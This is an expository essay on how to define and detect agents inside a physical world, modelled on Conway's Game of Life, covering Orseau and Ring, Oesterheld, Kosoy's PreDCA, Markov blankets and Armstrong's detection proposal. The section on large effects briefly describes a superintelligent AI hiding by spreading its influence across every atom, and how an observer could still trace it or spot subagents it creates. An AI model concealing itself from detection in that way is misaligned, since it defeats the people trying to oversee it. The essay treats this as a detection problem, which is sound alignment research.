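The rule of Conway's Game of Life doesn't refer to blocks or gliders, and no cell ever moves. Large enough patterns can carry out any computation, so the grid could contain something as intelligent as a person, and its cells would follow the same rule as the empty cells around it.

### An agent that its world computes

Hutter's AIXI runs on a machine outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), move the agent into the world in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory and can rewrite both, but a separate machine with unlimited speed still runs the program. In the second, the environment runs the program too. The agent's value is then

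$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ is the list of its earlier states.
- $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces that state next.
- $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The weights add up to 1.

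The best agent is the highest-value starting state that fits within a set number of bits. The formula contains no actions or observations.

In the Game of Life, the agent might start as a ten-by-ten square of cells, which allows $2^{100}$ possible agents. Orseau and Ring give an example in which the utility is 1 as long as one pattern inside the agent, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. If each of the first 1,000 steps has a weight of 0.001, a square whose heart lasts 40 steps has a value of 0.04, and one that blocks gliders well enough for its heart to last 400 steps has a value of 0.4.

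Once the world starts running, the boundary soon disappears. Influence can spread by one cell per step, so after five steps the square may have affected a 20-by-20 region, and its surroundings may have affected every cell of the original square. Orseau and Ring suggest that $\pi_t$ is then just a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function scores. They list "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they don't answer it.

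They also note that the best agent does not have to represent its utility function anywhere. For example, an observer who took the square apart might find no representation of the goal of keeping a heart intact.

### Which goal would explain a pattern?

Orseau and Ring start with a goal and look for the pattern that serves it best. An observer has to do the reverse and infer the goal from the pattern, which Oesterheld (2015) does with Bayes' theorem in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. Preference utilitarianism says that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld wanted to express this mathematically without assuming a list of who "everyone" is.

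He calls any finite set of cells, together with their values, a structure. The probability that structure $str$, present at step $i$, has utility function $u$ is

$$P(u\mid str@i)=\frac{P(str@i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}$$

$P(u)$ is a prior that favours simple utility functions, such as the universal prior. $P(str@i\mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational being who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen this structure for these cells at this step.

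Four cells in an otherwise empty grid show how this works. They have 16 possible arrangements. If all four are live, they form a block, which lasts forever. If three are live, the fourth comes alive at the next step and completes the block. So five arrangements lead to a permanent block, and the other 11 leave an empty grid after one step. Suppose the chooser picks at random among the arrangements that are best for its goal.

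| Utility function | Chance of choosing four live cells | Chance of choosing four dead cells |
|---|---|---|
| Live cells at step 100 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Empty grid at step 100 | 0 | 1/11 |
| Indifferent | 1/16 | 1/16 |

If the three utility functions have equal prior probability, the block wants there to be life with probability 0.76, and the four dead cells want an empty grid with probability 0.59. If indifference is three bits simpler than each of the other two, it gets eight times the prior probability of each, and these probabilities fall to 0.29 and 0.15.

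The method treats a result as weak evidence of a goal if most structures would have produced it anyway. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which goes up in almost any environment, so we wouldn't usually say that a structure wants it to go up.

Oesterheld deliberately treats a structure's goal as the purpose for which an imaginary being might have chosen it, since in a purely physical world there is no further fact about what the structure "really" intends. But this makes tools look like agents. A lock is very good at keeping a door shut, so Oesterheld's method would probably assign it that goal, much as the causal method assigned the carpenter's goal to Dennett's lectern when it included the carpenter.

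Oesterheld doesn't try to work out which structures are agents. He adds up the utilities of all of them, at every step of the history $h$:

$$\sum_i\sum_{str@i}\sum_u P(u\mid str@i)\,u(h)$$

He relies on meaningless structures being mostly indifferent, because a constant utility function doesn't affect which history is better. The four-cell example shows how much this depends on the prior. The structures also overlap. A ten-by-ten region contains $2^{100}$ different sets of cells, so the sum would count a pattern with a real goal many times, each time with a different selection of the surrounding cells. The sum can be calculated without deciding how many agents there are, but an agent's influence on the total depends partly on how many such sets contain it.

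Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. This would be hard to check because nobody can compute the sum. He also sets aside the problem of comparing individuals, which arises because the utility functions $u$ and $2u$ represent the same preferences, but $2u$ counts twice as much in the total.

### How few policies would do as well

Vanessa Kosoy measures agency by how unlikely it is that a random policy would achieve as much. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk she gave in 2022, defines the measure as

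$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\in\xi}\big[\,U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)\ \ge\ U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*)\,\big]$$

Here $G$ is a program, $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the boundary that its inputs and outputs cross, and $G^*$ is the policy it follows. $U$ gives the world's utility if a given policy operated inside that boundary. The observer draws random policies $\pi$ from a distribution $\xi$. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as $G^*$, then $g$ is 10 bits. The overall score is $g-K(U)$, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$.

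Suppose a pattern with a heart meets ten gliders in turn and can respond to each in one of four ways. There are $2^{20}$ possible sequences of responses, which we treat as equally likely. The lengths in the table are invented for the example.

| Utility function | $K(U)$ | Policies that do as well | $g$ | $g-K(U)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the heart intact | 12 | 1 in 32,768 | 15 | 3 |
| Stay active | 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 | −4 |
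| Respond in exactly this way | 25 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | −5 |

The probability that the pattern has a given utility function $U$ is proportional to $2^{g-K(U)}$. The goal of keeping the heart intact is therefore 128 times as probable as the goal of staying active, and 256 times as probable as the contrived goal in the last row.

The score depends heavily on how random policies are chosen. If an observer thinks a block could have changed in various ways at every step, very few random policies would keep it unchanged, so the block gets a high score for staying as it is. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suggest a distribution that favours simple policies. If "never change" takes 5 bits to write, a random policy has at least a 1 in 32 chance of never changing the block, so the block's $g$ for staying as it is can't be more than 5 bits. A utility function that takes 6 bits to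 write would then make its score negative.

But this also limits the scores of real agents. A policy with an $n$-bit program has a $g$ of at most $n$. A machine made of a $c$-bit planner and a utility function $U$ needs about $K(U)+c$ bits, so its score for $U$ can't be much higher than $c$. Even a very capable agent would get a low score if its planner had a short program. The odds in *Agents and Devices* have the same kind of ceiling for the same reason.

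In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes a version that also attributes beliefs. It selects the combination of utility function and prior that makes the policy look most successful, and penalises both for complexity. She thinks this avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants, because a utility function that rewards whatever the system does takes about as many bits to specify as it explains.

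That deals with contrived utility functions, but the measure assumes that an agent is trying to maximise something and counts everything else as failure. For example, a person might set an alarm for six every night and sleep until eight. Nearly every policy is at least as good as theirs for getting up at six, so the measure gives that goal almost no credit and favours the goal of sleeping late. It therefore assumes, without evidence, that the person is not weak-willed.

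Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions under the same prior, the functions must be equivalent in a technical sense. A later correction to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

### Finding the user of an AI

Kosoy's measure applies to programs with boundaries, but the laws of physics don't define either programs or boundaries. For AIXI, a full description of the world has to include "bridge rules" that specify which physical events are its inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel object that the rules for a robot are about as complicated as the rules for a clump of dust in outer space, so an agent like AIXI would initially think it was as likely to be the dust as the robot.

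They instead have each hypothesis cover both the state of the world and the outputs of programs. The world runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different. For example, suppose a machine in the Game of Life tests whether a number is prime, finds that it is, and sends out a glider. If the program had given the opposite answer, there would be no glider, so this world runs the program.

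The world may depend on a program's output only probabilistically. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 1 and 0.2 if it were 0. The two distributions overlap by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. On Kosoy and Appel's account, the probability that the world isn't running the program is then at most 0.3.

This method can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might reveal effects the observer had missed. An observer relying on this method could therefore never be sure that there were no other agents, which Potapov and Rodionov write as $N=0$.

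PreDCA is Kosoy's proposal for using these tools to make an AI serve its user. The name stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance.

1. The AI works out which programs the world runs, and scores them for agency.
2. It looks for its precursors, meaning the agents that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable would be one of them.
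3. From these it picks out the user, who should have a close causal connection to the AI when it starts up and a $g$ in the human range. The upper limit is there in case the AI is part of a simulation, so that it doesn't mistake a superintelligent simulator for its user.
4. It infers the user's utility function and maximises it.

The AI considers only what the user wanted before the AI was switched on, so it has nothing to gain from changing what they want. In the 2023 version, which Kosoy renamed physicalist superimitation, the AI could instead identify the user by a causal loop, in which the user reads everything the AI writes and the AI can see much of what the user does. It would discard any hypothesis about the world that didn't contain exactly one user.

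All of this is still informal. Kosoy asks where a person's boundary is. The inputs might be light on the retina or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and someone's inner monologue might count as an output. She expects the theory to resolve such questions, but says she doesn't know how it would work out for humans.

The original framework also restricted what an agent could want, because it required that running more computations could never make things worse. A selfish agent would have to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome, and no agent could prefer an empty world to a terrible one. Kosoy and Appel admit that people seem to have preferences the framework rules out. An AI that used it would have misunderstood those people. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) continues the work, and Kosoy now considers the problem apparently solved.

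### Markov blankets

Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how things such as living organisms keep themselves going, suggests looking for boundaries in the probabilities. A set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket for the internal variables $I$ if, given $B$, they are independent of all the external variables $E$:

$$P(I,E\mid B)=P(I\mid B)\,P(E\mid B)$$

The blanket consists of sensory variables, which the internal variables don't directly influence, and active variables, which the external variables don't directly influence. For a person, these would be roughly the sense organs and the muscles. An observer could search the world for divisions of this kind and treat each one as the boundary of a possible agent.

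Jelle Bruineberg and others objected in 2022 that this confuses two kinds of blanket. In Judea Pearl's work, where the term comes from, a blanket is the set of variables in a statistical model that we need to predict another variable. Finding a blanket in the model doesn't imply that there is a physical boundary in the same place.

The Game of Life supports this objection. Each cell at each step, even a dead cell in an empty region, has a blanket in Pearl's sense: the nine cells that determined its value, the nine cells at the next step that it helps to determine, and the 24 other cells that help to determine those.

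Requiring sensory and active parts doesn't help much. In any five-by-five patch, we can call the centre cell internal, the ring of eight cells around it active, and the outer ring of 16 cells sensory. Cells directly influence only their neighbours, so the centre can't directly influence the sensory ring, and cells outside the patch can't directly influence the active ring. Every five-by-five patch of the grid therefore has the right pattern of influences, even if it is empty.

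The equation is harder to satisfy. Suppose a larger patch has the same double wall, and outside it there may be a gun, a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals. A glider that crossed the wall a while ago could now be inside, with the wall blank again. Even if we know the wall is blank, learning that there is a gun makes a glider inside more likely. The inside and outside are not independent given the wall, so the wall isn't a blanket. Whether any other set of cells is a blanket depends on the probabilities we assign to the possible states of the grid, which the rule of the game doesn't supply.

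Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed in 2021 that different works on the free energy principle had used non-equivalent definitions of Markov blankets, and that important steps in the original argument fail without extra assumptions. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these observations concerned an early formulation, and discussed how the parts of a system with a blanket can influence one another.

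A defender could also reasonably answer the complaint about empty patches by saying that a blanket is meant only to mark out a thing, and that being an agent takes more. But blankets would then provide only candidates, and the observer would still need a test of agency such as Kosoy's score.

### Looking for large effects

Some agents should be easy to find without a definition of their boundaries. Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Detecting agents and subagents* that a superintelligent AI would stand out because of its effect on the future. He defines an agent as the part of the present that would be most valuable to know about or to change.

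To make this more precise, he imagines an observer that wants only to gather resources. It sees everything at one moment but can pass on only a limited amount of information to a copy of itself, which will then act. In a Game of Life region of a million cells, giving a pattern's position takes about 20 bits. With a limit of 100 bits, the observer could give the position of one important pattern and use the other 80 bits to describe it. It would probably choose a rival that was about to take over the grid.

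An AI might try to hide by making its behaviour depend on the position of every atom in the solar system, so that every atom would be important. Armstrong argues that the observer could still trace this importance to the AI by imagining the world without it, since the atoms would then no longer be important. The method might also reveal when one AI has created another, because the first AI's importance would suddenly drop as the second's rose. This drop wouldn't happen if the first AI still controlled the second, since changing the first one's goal would still be very valuable.

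A commenter objected that this defines powerful things rather than agents. For example, an asteroid on course for the Earth would be extremely valuable to know about, but it isn't an agent. Armstrong accepts that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents, but points out that anything it picks out by mistake must also be important. That makes it useful for spotting a dangerous AI. It is much less useful to an AI looking for people whose wishes it should respect, because some people, such as newborn babies, have very little effect on what happens to the solar system.

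### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel and colleagues think the boundary problem has no unique solution. In their account, the boundary is one of the choices that make up an observer's frame, and agency is always relative to a frame. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could be part of the agent or the world, depending on what the person is doing.

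The choice of boundary can also change mathematical quantities such as the optimal policy. In an example that Abel and colleagues take from Nan Jiang, a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers.

It seems right that we can't call something an agent without making choices of this kind. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is less clear, since they also suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict or explain.

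A theory can be general even if its results depend on the frame of reference. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and physics has a rule for converting one into the other. A theory of mind could likewise take the frame as an extra input, but it doesn't yet have a conversion rule. The closest result so far is that changing the programming language changes description lengths, and with them the 2023 version of Kosoy's measure, by at most a constant.

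An observer could also include the boundary in the description and count its bits. In a 100-by-100 region of the Game of Life, it takes about 13 bits to specify the position of a ten-by-ten square, but 10,000 bits to specify an arbitrary set of cells. A contrived boundary would therefore have to make the world much easier to predict before it was worth using. This rules out most absurd boundaries without anyone choosing one in advance, though the observer still needs a language for the descriptions.

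Another part of the frame, the standard for meaningful goals, might come from the system itself. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals on the self-maintenance of autonomous systems. Under a strict version of this idea, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees would have no goal, because its output does nothing to keep it going. For the same reason, neither would a working thermostat, nor many machines we might want to call agents. We would also need to know what the "self" is before we could tell whether a system was maintaining it.

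For an AI meant to help people, some of these choices matter much more than others. Whether the stick counts as part of the person makes little difference, because the person wants much the same things with or without it. But if the AI treats two people who share a household as one agent, it may predict the household's behavior very well and never notice that one of them always gives in to the other.
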